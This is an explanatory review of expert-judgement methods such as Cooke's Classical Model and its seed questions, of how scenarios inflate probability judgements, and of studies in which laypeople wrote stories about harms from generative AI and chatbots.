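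Analysts usually let software choose the cutoff that gives the best-scoring combination. This often leaves a single expert with all the weight, as in 12 of the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Experts with no weight still have some influence, because their answers help set the range over which the software scores everyone. In a study of ice sheets, removing one expert who had no weight lowered the combination's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

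Cooke considers proper scoring rules such as the Brier score unfit for scoring the seed questions. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022), he gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of heads at 50% on each of 100 tosses. Her Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. He also objects that a badly calibrated forecaster can outscore a perfectly calibrated one through better discrimination. Rewarding discrimination this way is sensible in a contest between forecasters but less helpful to an analyst who wants to use an expert's probabilities directly in a risk model.

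### How much ten questions can tell

Expert B passed the test even though four of the ten answers fell outside her 90% ranges. By a common rule of thumb, tests of this kind need at least five expected observations in every bin. Each outer bin should catch only 5% of the answers, so meeting the rule would take 100 seed questions, and ten questions give an expected count of only one half. Cooke accepts that ten questions reveal only gross differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that spares them a long questionnaire. Hanea and Nane found by simulation that with ten questions, the distribution of the statistic in step 4 is far from chi-square. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with up to 35 target questions and at least a one-day workshop.

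Such a blunt test is still good enough for removing the worst experts, because experts differ enormously. In the 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, and ten questions are enough to detect a difference of that size.

Statistical accuracy is a poor basis for setting the weights among experts who pass. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers to ten questions differed only in four medians. One of them got those four medians exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts towards the lower bin, her statistical accuracy was 0.39, while the other expert got 0.83, the highest possible score with ten questions. Hanea and Nane say that a gap like this should not count as evidence that one expert is much better calibrated. But if the two were equally informative, the weighting formula would give the expert with the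 better medians less than half the weight of the other.

### Why averaging quantiles misleads

Step 7 averages the experts' probabilities. Many analysts average the experts' quantiles instead because it is easier, even though the result can be a narrow range that none of the experts believes. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, two experts' 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11 average to 5 to 6.

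Experts on real panels disagree enough for this to matter. Colson and Cooke report that equally weighted quantile averages were statistically inaccurate (p < 0.05) in 18 of the 33 studies, with p < 0.001 in nine of those. The best single expert had a p-value below 0.05 in only seven studies.

Averaging experts' medians is also quantile averaging, so the same problem arises when someone wants only a best guess. In a US study of foodborne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

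Across 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.65 times the error from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times the error from equally weighted ones. Cooke and colleagues describe these as error reductions of 65% and 46%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of 39% and 32%. So most of the gain comes from combining whole distributions rather than medians, which requires no seed questions.

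### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Most individual experts do badly on these tests. Fewer than a third of those in the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert elicitation*). Of the 530 experts in a later set of 49 studies, with 580 seed questions, about three-quarters had a p-value below 0.05.

Combinations of experts' distributions score much better, even with equal weights. Hanea and Nane scored three combinations for each of 74 studies, one of them equally weighted, and only 6.7% of the combinations scored below 0.05. Experts who give narrow ranges often put them in different places, so the average of their distributions is wide. Averaging with equal weights therefore already avoids much of the overconfidence, and performance weighting has to improve on equal weighting to be worth using.

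It nearly always does on the seed questions that set the weights, with a better combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) in 32 of the 33 studies. That is a weak test because the answers to those questions were used to set the weights. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and averaged the results over all possible splits. For a study with ten questions, that means averaging over the 45 ways to hold out two.

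Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about one in five million. But the advantage came from narrower ranges. Mean statistical accuracy was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 is not bad in itself. But a test on two or three questions can hardly detect overconfidence. If a combination's 90% range misses one of two answers, its statistical accuracy can still be 0.19. Because the comparison multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, performance weighting could make up for its lower statistical accuracy by being about 26% more informative. In the earlier 33 studies, it was about twice as informative, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as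 wide.

The result is good evidence that performance weighting narrows ranges but modestly worsens calibration. Performance weighting therefore suits someone who can't act on a very wide range. An analyst who mainly fears underestimating the worst case has more reason to keep equal weights.

The benefit also depends on how accurate the best expert is. The combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was lower. The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which three questions were held out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their test supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

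### The dispute over cross-validation

Robert Clemen first questioned in 2008 whether the Classical Model's advantage would survive on questions that had not set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible split of the questions. The main results were:

| Analysis | Questions held out | Performance weighting ahead |
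|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | About a fifth | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | About a fifth | 42 of 49 studies |

Clemen's result is compatible with no difference, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 14 tosses about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weighting in an analysis of 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

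Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two forecasts fit the data equally well, so each expert gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's. The first expert then gets 80% of the weight, and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads, which leaves 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head likewise leaves 32% for the missing head. When each of the ten tosses is predicted this way, the combined forecasts give the actual results about 1% of the probability that equal weights would give them.

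In this example, the bias is weaker but still present when the analyst holds out two tosses. The later tests may therefore slightly understate the case for performance weighting. Colson and Cooke also say that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those of the standard software, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against it.

The five results in the table are far from independent. The 49 studies extend the set of 33, and Cooke is an author of both analyses. Thomas Mazzuchi, one of Cooke's co-authors on the 2020 paper, also worked on the Eggstaff study. The less favourable results came from people outside this group, but so did some support. Wilson and Farrow (2018) also found that equal weighting did worse in the older data.

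Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are worthwhile. An experiment could give experts two sets of questions with known answers, using one set as seeds and the other as targets. This would test whether weights based on an analyst's chosen seed questions also work for the questions she cares about, which cross-validation doesn't test. Hanea and Nane answer critics by defending the method's logic, without supplying such an experiment. They repeat Cooke's challenge to anyone who accepts his principles for a rational consensus to name a further principle that the method breaks, and they know of nobody who has done so.

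### Are the experts interchangeable?

Wilson and Farrow also worried that an expert's high score might reflect a good day or a lucky choice of questions rather than a lasting trait. Cooke and colleagues call the extreme version of this idea the Random Expert Hypothesis. To test it, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each seed question among the experts, scored the resulting artificial experts, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If real experts are interchangeable, a real panel should look like a typical shuffled one. Otherwise, shuffling should mix good experts' answers with those of bad ones and make extreme scores rarer.

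In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel had higher average statistical accuracy than 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Real and shuffled panels differed more clearly in their lowest scores than in their highest, which suggests that seed questions are more useful for identifying bad experts than for picking the best one. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

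They also argue that rejecting the hypothesis refutes the claim that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. That doesn't follow. Experts can differ in skill while ten questions measure the difference too poorly to produce useful weights. Nor does shuffling separate lasting skill from something that affected one expert's whole session, such as a misunderstanding of what a 5% quantile is. (A misunderstanding like that would still be a good reason to give her less weight on the target questions.)

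### Does skill carry over to other questions?

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence about lasting skill, because they score people on many real forecasts over months. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied a competition funded by the US intelligence research agency that had also funded the Good Judgment Project. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 geopolitical questions. Their accuracy on the first half of the questions correlated at 0.36 to 0.40 with their accuracy on the second half, depending on the measure. In 2019, with 547 paid forecasters and 398 questions, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.60 on two of the same measures. Part of the increase may be due to better measurement, since the average participant answered 14 questions in 2018 and 55 in 2019.

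So skill persists, at least from one set of geopolitical questions to the next, but it is much harder to detect with a quick quiz. Before the 2018 season, participants answered 50 true-or-false questions about politics and rated their confidence, a test that Himmelstein and colleagues modelled on Cooke's approach. Overconfidence on the quiz had a correlation of only about −0.15 with forecasting accuracy, which accounts for about 2% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. This suggests that general knowledge questions make poor seeds, though it is not a fair test of the Classical Model, which asks for quantiles and uses seed questions close to the target.

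Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge did. Weighting people by predicted skill improved the group's forecasts of new questions, from a Brier score of 0.271 (on the scale from 0 to 2) to 0.236 with the best method. Weights based on the tests alone reached 0.239, after the researchers had used earlier questions to measure how well each test predicted accuracy. An analyst without track records could therefore get much of the benefit from a set of tests, provided someone has already checked them on similar questions.

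Experts' skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. They therefore want seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions.

### Seed questions for AI

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how close they are to the target field and by whether the answer exists yet. They rank highest the questions that come from the target field and have answers that will appear shortly after the elicitation. The table applies their ranking to AI, with invented examples.

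| Field | Answer | Rating | Possible question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Not yet known | Most desirable | What will a named company's next model score on a named test in its first independent evaluation? |
| AI | Known but unpublished | Reasonably desirable | In an evaluator's unreleased trial, what percentage of attempts at a task succeeded? |
| Neighbouring | Not yet known | Reasonably desirable | How much electricity will official statistics say a country's data centres used this year? |
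| Neighbouring | Already known | Last resort | How many years did an earlier technology take to spread from 10% to 50% of firms? |

Sometimes test questions can only come from neighbouring fields. Analysts needed to know how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently infected, but they had no data on that pair. They instead asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. A panel on a new kind of AI system could similarly answer questions about an older system in the same job, or about the new system in a job where someone has already measured its performance.

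Ten questions about test scores would make a poor set, though, because the answers would be correlated and the p-value in step 4 assumes they are independent. A better set would also cover prices, adoption, reported incidents and how well people do with and without AI help. Scores close to 0% or 100% are also a problem, because experts tend to give the limit itself as one of their quantiles, which the method doesn't allow.

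The format rule is a bigger obstacle for AI risk. Many of the target questions concern the probability of a single event, such as a catastrophe before 2100, but analysts usually use the Classical Model with quantiles of continuous quantities. Cooke proposed a version for probabilities, but it needs many more seed questions, and analysts have rarely used it. Hanea and Nane also advise against mixing the two formats in one study. An analyst could ask about a quantity instead, such as yearly financial losses from AI-enabled fraud. The seed questions would then match the target's format, but they would still test the experts only over weeks or months.

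Inside knowledge could also bias the test. An employee of an AI company may have seen an unpublished result that an academic has to estimate, and she would then earn a higher weight for her access rather than her judgement. The safest seed questions for a mixed panel are ones whose answers do not exist yet, or are known only to someone with no connection to any of the experts.

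## What writing or reading a scenario does to probability judgements

Suppose a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of coming true. If each step had a 90% chance, the figure would be 43%. Adding a ninth step can only lower the probability, even if the step fits the story well.

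The 17% applies to the story exactly as told. The ending can be far more probable if other routes lead to it. But even a reader who finds every step convincing should expect at least one of them not to happen as described. Many readers instead expect the whole story to come true, because a detail that makes a story less probable can also make it more believable.

### How details make a story more believable

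The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. In 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested for it in forecasts about 1983, and they published the results the next year. They asked people to judge the probability of an outcome, either alone or together with a possible cause. The participants were 245 students and 115 attendees of a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and most of the attendees were professional analysts. The estimates are geometric means.

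| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

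The right-hand figure should be lower in every row, because floods that follow an earthquake are only some of all floods. Yet the forecasters rated an invasion and a diplomatic break together as more than three times as probable as a diplomatic break alone.

No individual contradicted herself, because each person saw only one version. A forecaster who reads about an invasion of Poland learns that somebody considers it possible, and she might reasonably raise her estimate. On this interpretation, the other group made the mistake by failing to think of an invasion.

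But people also make the error when they see both statements side by side, where this defence doesn't work. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second answer. When the second statement gave the age of a different, unrelated man, only 29% of another group chose it, so the link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error. People also made the error with money at stake. When 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls, 65% chose a sequence that was identical to another option except for one extra roll at the start.

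Adding a motive can raise an event's judged probability, just as adding a cause can. In another problem, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. "He killed one of his employees" got an average rank of 3.17, where 1 is the most probable. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, the rank improved to 2.90. Across several such problems, a motive tended to raise the judged probability if it had the qualities that scenario writers look for in a detail: it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely itself, and was not something people would have thought of anyway.

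Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so their percentages don't tell us how common it is in ordinary forecasting. They also warned of a related bias, which is to overestimate the probability of outcomes that need many things to go right. A plan with the eight steps above fails 83% of the time. Even failure at the first step, which has a 20% chance, is more probable than success. But success makes one coherent story while failure is spread over many, which may be partly why people write optimistic scenarios about their own projects.

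### Why separate scenarios add up to more than 100%

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If s stands for support, the judged probability of A rather than B is

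s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When someone splits a general description into named parts, the parts usually have more support between them than the whole had, because the names remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them more vivid. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a country has four possible futures, each with a support of 1 when named. An analyst asks about them one at a time, so the other three merge into "anything else". If merging reduces their combined support from 3 to 2, the named future gets a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The same happens for each of the four, so the four probabilities total 133%.

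With only two possible futures, no alternatives are lumped together, so the probabilities add up to 100%. An expert can therefore be perfectly consistent about whether one scenario will happen, yet assign probabilities to a whole set of scenarios that total far more than 100%. The theory also allows for the conjunction fallacy, because it doesn't require the whole to have at least as much support as one of its named parts.

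### Imagining one outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed plot. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined a Carter victory considered it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The groups differed only in what the experimenter had told them to imagine, so nothing about the election could justify the difference.

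In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game. But the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record, so the effect varied even between predictions about the same team.

Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll took this as a sign that events seem more probable when they are easier to picture, which is the availability bias again. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that the effect can extend to behaviour. They used a script to have some homeowners picture themselves enjoying cable television, and gave others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed,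 compared with about 20% of the second. This is good evidence that imagining a product makes people more likely to buy it, though a purchase is not a probability judgement.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that they became more confident it was true. He proposed that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and then check how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they frame the problem around it, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and search for information that bears on it. They consider the alternatives less, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards.

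Both accounts fit Carroll's results. If vividness is the cause, a dry summary should inflate workshop participants' probability judgements less than a film would. If Koehler is right, telling participants to treat a future as real is enough to make them judge it more likely, however dull the text. Facilitators often give that instruction on purpose, so that participants don't waste the day arguing about whether the future could happen.

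Imagining a scenario may make someone's probability more accurate if they had never considered the possibility before. But it raises the probabilities people give to likely and unlikely scenarios alike, so the person who chooses the scenario has some control over the estimate.

### Whether a second story undoes the first

If explaining an outcome makes it seem too likely, explaining the opposite outcome may correct the bias. Craig Anderson tested this in a 1982 experiment, which Litchfield and Fan (2007) describe in detail in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*. Participants read data on firefighters' willingness to take risks and their success at work. Some then had to explain why the two went together, or why they conflicted, before the experimenter revealed that the data were fictional. People who had written one explanation still rated the relationship as stronger than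 people who had written none. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, greatly reduced the bias, but people still somewhat favoured the relationship they had explained first.

Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported in 1995 that any plausible second story may be enough to make people reconsider the first, even if it isn't the exact opposite. They used sports predictions and knowledgeable participants, so they could judge plausibility from past results and expert predictions. Nobody can judge the plausibility of a scenario set in 2050 that way, and a participant who finds the second story far-fetched may dismiss it.

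Dougherty, Gettys and Thomas (1997) found that people sometimes think of several explanations without being prompted. Asking for a second explanation should therefore most help people who would have stopped at the first.

Asking for more explanations can also backfire. Litchfield and Fan gave people a case about a burger chain whose employees kept stealing food, and asked them to write one or more explanations. Those who wrote several became more willing to postpone action and look for information. But some of the evidence suggested that people with several good explanations could feel they didn't need more data. The experiments measured what people wanted to do next and did not score any probabilities.

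### What happened when political experts imagined many futures

In scenario planning, a group works through several possible futures before making a long-range decision. Government agencies in the US and France started doing this in the 1950s, and it became popular with companies after the oil company Shell responded well to the 1973 oil crisis. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) note in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it by 1981. But their literature search found only three experiments on whether it changes managers' judgement, and all three used students as participants.

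Consultants who sell scenario planning often present it as a remedy for overconfidence. They could mean that it widens people's ranges, improves their calibration, or leads to better decisions, and each of these can happen without the others. For example, workshop participants can notice an inexpensive precaution, and so make a better decision, without improving their probability judgements.

Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts, asking them to imagine many ways Canada could fall apart and many possible futures for the Japanese economy. He reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to a 2006 summary on Econlib, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

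Support theory predicts this. It may also explain why a second story helped Hirt and Markman's participants while scenarios made the judgements of Tetlock's experts worse. If only one of two teams can win a game, a higher probability for one means a lower probability for the other. The breakup of Canada could take many forms, and an expert who thinks about them one at a time can raise the probability of each without lowering the others.

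An analyst could bring the total back to 100% by dividing every probability by 1.58, which would turn a 30% chance into 19%. This wouldn't remove the distortion if the exercise had inflated some futures more than others. The experts' accuracy also fell, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The drop in accuracy is much weaker evidence than the 158% total, since it comes from only two topics and Canada stayed together. The same exercise might have improved the forecasts of experts on a country that did break up, such as the Soviet Union.

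The experts most affected were "foxes" who specialized in the region. Tetlock called experts "foxes" if they draw on many different ideas and "hedgehogs" if they explain most things with one big theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his study. But a fox with detailed knowledge of Canada can build a convincing story for almost any outcome, while a hedgehog rejects the stories that don't fit her theory. Similarly, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to deny that history had nearly taken a different course.

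### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

A later study by Tetlock and others is more favourable to scenarios and has the advantage of many more outcomes. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters in the first year of the Good Judgment Project to scenario training, probability training or no training. They analysed forecasts from 1,593 people on 85 closed questions.

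Scenario training and probability training each took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught forecasters to come up with new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar events, average several estimates and watch out for overconfidence. Both groups scored better than the untrained forecasters, but probability training worked better.

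Scenario training seems to have helped mainly early in the life of a question. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, untrained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.43 in the first week, on the scale from 0 to 2, and those with scenario training had 0.39. (These are simple averages over three ways of organizing the forecasters.) Later, the gap was less than 0.01. Probability training improved the score by about 0.06 in the first week and by 0.04 in the last. Scenario training may have helped more at the start because imagining different futures is most useful before the news has ruled many of them out.

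Training also improved calibration. All three groups were overconfident, the untrained forecasters most of all. But the evidence is modest (p = 0.04), and because the test compared all three groups at once, it doesn't establish how much scenario training contributed by itself.

The course also warned forecasters against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's experts had made these errors. No group learned to write scenarios without the warnings, so the gain could have come from the warnings, the scenarios or both. In the second year, the researchers kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training.

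### Wider ranges

The best-known evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence comes from *Multiple scenario development* (Schoemaker, 1993), in which business students chose a strategic issue and gave 90% ranges for quantities such as market share or profit margin. Their ranges were wider after a scenario exercise. Schoemaker's explanation is that detailed stories make people overestimate remote possibilities, as in the conjunction fallacy, and that this bias offsets their tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

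The two biases would produce good calibration if they were equally strong, but there is no reason to expect that. The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they had spent more time on the question. Wider ranges from overconfident people are probably an improvement, but Schoemaker's result doesn't show how often the ranges contained the true value.

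Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek seemed to find the opposite in 1996. They gave psychology students one or more scenarios about topics such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Compared with a control group, the students became more confident in their 50-year forecasts. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because only one study had a control group, or because the business students knew more about their topics.

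The two studies may also have measured different things. A person can be more confident in her best guess and still give a wider range, as Hu and Simmons found when they asked people to spread probability over boxes. The business students also picked their own issues and presumably wrote much of their own material, while the psychology students read what the researchers gave them. Either difference could explain why the studies' results conflict.

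A newer experiment shows how much the width of a range can depend on a single word. It concerns Intuitive Logics, a standard method of scenario planning. Participants list the forces that could affect an issue and draw diagrams of how these forces influence each other. For each diagram they choose two outcomes that are extreme but still "plausible". They then take the two diagrams with the most uncertain and important outcomes, combine them in a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each of its four cells. (The four stories cover combinations of extremes, so much of the probability may lie in the space between them. Whether such stories should carry probabilities at all is a separate dispute.)

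In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) gave finished diagrams to 264 people with university degrees. The participants then gave high and low values for monthly Covid-19 deaths in England and for the median UK house price a year after August 2021, when it was £264,244. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" ones, and others for "surprising" ones. The average gap between the high and low house prices was about £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising".

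"Surprising" also produced the widest ranges for Covid deaths, although a few enormous answers seem to have raised the average. "Plausible" and "probable" gave similar ranges on that topic, which is a problem for a method that relies on "plausible" to get people to think beyond the probable. Diagrams with more causes made no reliable difference on either topic.

Everyone in the experiment saw diagrams, so it tested the wording of the request, not whether scenarios widen ranges. It also doesn't show that the word "surprising" gives people better ranges. A range of £193,000 is very wide for a one-year forecast of the price of a £264,000 house, and a hit rate based on only two quantities would give almost no evidence about calibration. The wording is useful for finding cases that a plan should survive, but it would be a mistake to treat the answers as 90% ranges.

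### Better decisions

Phadnis and colleagues ran their study in three workshops at US transport agencies, with company owners, transport executives and government planners who were choosing investments for the next 30 years. The researchers supplied three or four scenarios and randomly assigned each expert to one. The experts read their scenario in advance, watched a video about it and discussed it in a group. In the afternoon, the whole workshop compared the results from all the scenarios.

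At a seaport, 70% of the experts' individual judgements had changed after the workshop. Some experts became more confident in their recommendations and others less, and some changed their minds about an investment. The shifts in confidence nearly cancelled out, so average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it.

The direction of the changes partly followed the scenario. After experts worked with only one scenario, 63% of the changes in their judgements of investments that were useful in it were favourable, and 69% of the changes for investments that were wasteful in it were unfavourable. This link is partly to be expected, because the same group of experts had voted on which investments were useful. Still, it suggests that an expert's advice on a 30-year investment can depend on which scenario she happened to get, which is a good reason to use more than one.

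The third workshop was about preferences for flexibility. Its 27 experts recommended strategies for 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The least flexible strategy made up 65% of recommendations before the workshop and 50% afterwards. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Flexible strategies are also not always better. They help if the future turns out to be hard to predict, but they waste time if a bridge is about to fail.

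*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts more directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

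This is the best evidence here that scenarios can change decisions in a useful direction. A strategy that survives the worst case is valuable when nobody can trust the probabilities. But someone who greatly overestimates the chance of the worst case would choose the same strategy, so the result doesn't show whether scenarios made people's probabilities more accurate. If the worst case is very unlikely, the safe choice may not be worth its drawbacks.

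Other evidence on decisions is weaker. A 2013 experiment by Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios made students less sensitive to the way a choice was worded and improved the quality of their decisions, but the students rated that quality themselves. A 2001 field study found that firms that used scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that successful firms may be more likely to use it.

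Of the studies of several scenarios in the table, only the tournament measured calibration directly over many questions.

| Study | Source of the scenarios | Outcome measured | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | Experts imagined them on request | Sum and accuracy of probabilities | Same experts beforehand |
| Mellers and colleagues | Forecasters learned to write their own | Accuracy and calibration | Random groups with other or no training |
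| Schoemaker | Students, on issues they chose | Width of ranges | Same students beforehand |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Researchers | Confidence in forecasts | Control group |
| Derbyshire and colleagues | Researchers, as diagrams | Width of ranges | Groups with different wording |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Researchers | Confidence and choices | Same experts beforehand |
| Gong and colleagues | Researchers | Choices | Group with forecasts |

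### Asking for the parts

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the basic version, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. When students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When they instead estimated "how many of the 100 participants" belonged to each group, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%.

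An analyst could do the same with a scenario by asking for separate probabilities of the ending and the main cause before asking for the probability of both. It's less clear how well this would work for a one-off event, because a reader can picture 100 men in a survey but has no obvious group of 100 futures to count. In problems about the character of a single person, Tversky and Kahneman found the error much harder to remove, even with explicit arguments and bets.

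An analyst can ask people to divide 100 points among a set of scenarios and an "anything else" option. This makes a total of 158% impossible, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible division. Participants may give a few points to a far-fetched scenario only because it is on the form, as Hu and Simmons suspected of people who fill in boxes.

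## What laypeople and stakeholders produce when they write AI scenarios

In a growing number of studies on AI, members of the public write the scenarios themselves, and researchers search the stories for harms that a company or regulator might overlook. The writers usually give no probabilities, and the researchers don't present the stories as forecasts. But a reader who learns that most writers worried about fake news can easily conclude that it is the most likely harm.

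### From a prompt to a list of themes

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, collected stories that residents of the European Union wrote about generative AI in the news media. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 52 technology developers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

Participants first read about what generative AI can and can't do. They then wrote a fictional story of about 300 words on how it could create "risks or negative impacts" for the news environment. The story needed a plot and characters with goals, and had to be set in the writer's own society five years later. The main character had to be a consumer, creator or developer, depending on the writer's group. Everyone earned £11, plus another £2 if the researchers ranked their story in the top 10% for being creative,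 specific, believable and plausible. Participants also suggested ways to reduce the risks and said whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change their story.

The researchers kept 119 of the 156 stories. They dropped 20 that were off topic and 17 that they suspected a language model had written. They suspected a story if it showed at least two of four warning signs, which included a writing time under 20 minutes and a score of at least 50% from an AI-text detector.

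To find the themes, two researchers independently read 30 stories and labelled the impacts in them. They agreed on a joint set of labels, and one of them labelled the remaining stories, adding labels when new impacts appeared. The whole team then settled the final list in three long meetings. Another team might have divided the themes differently, so the number of themes depends partly on how the stories were coded.

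The final list had ten themes and fifty specific impacts. Nearly every writer described a decline in the quality of journalism, for example through errors or clickbait, and content creators described it in the most detail. Job losses and fake news were also common in all three groups. Most descriptions of harm to well-being, such as addiction or depression, came from news consumers, and the few stories about hacking came from developers.

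These differences may arise because people know most about the harms closest to them, or because the researchers told each group whose point of view to write from. A story about a news consumer is more likely to deal with that consumer's well-being, whoever writes it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed some developers to write about consumers and some consumers to write about developers.

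The groups' opinions of the labelling duty are also hard to compare. The share who thought it would have no effect was 29% among content creators and 15% among news consumers. Each group gave fewer than 40 answers, so a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six.

### What the instructions put into the stories

The news study asked participants for harms, so we can't tell from it whether they expected AI to be good or bad for the news overall. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) used a more open prompt, asking people in the US for stories about the future impact of personal chatbots, "whether desirable or undesirable", and analysed 106 of them. A story could contain several kinds of impact.

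| Impact | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories | 5 stories |
| Undesirable | 40 stories | 26 stories |

The writers were about evenly divided on what chatbots would do for individuals, but much more negative about their effects on society. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that people see value in chatbots for themselves but fear the wider consequences. The story format may explain some of this pattern, because a short story about a character with a goal naturally ends with something happening to that character. That could explain why so few benefits to society appeared, but not why harms to society were five times as common as benefits.

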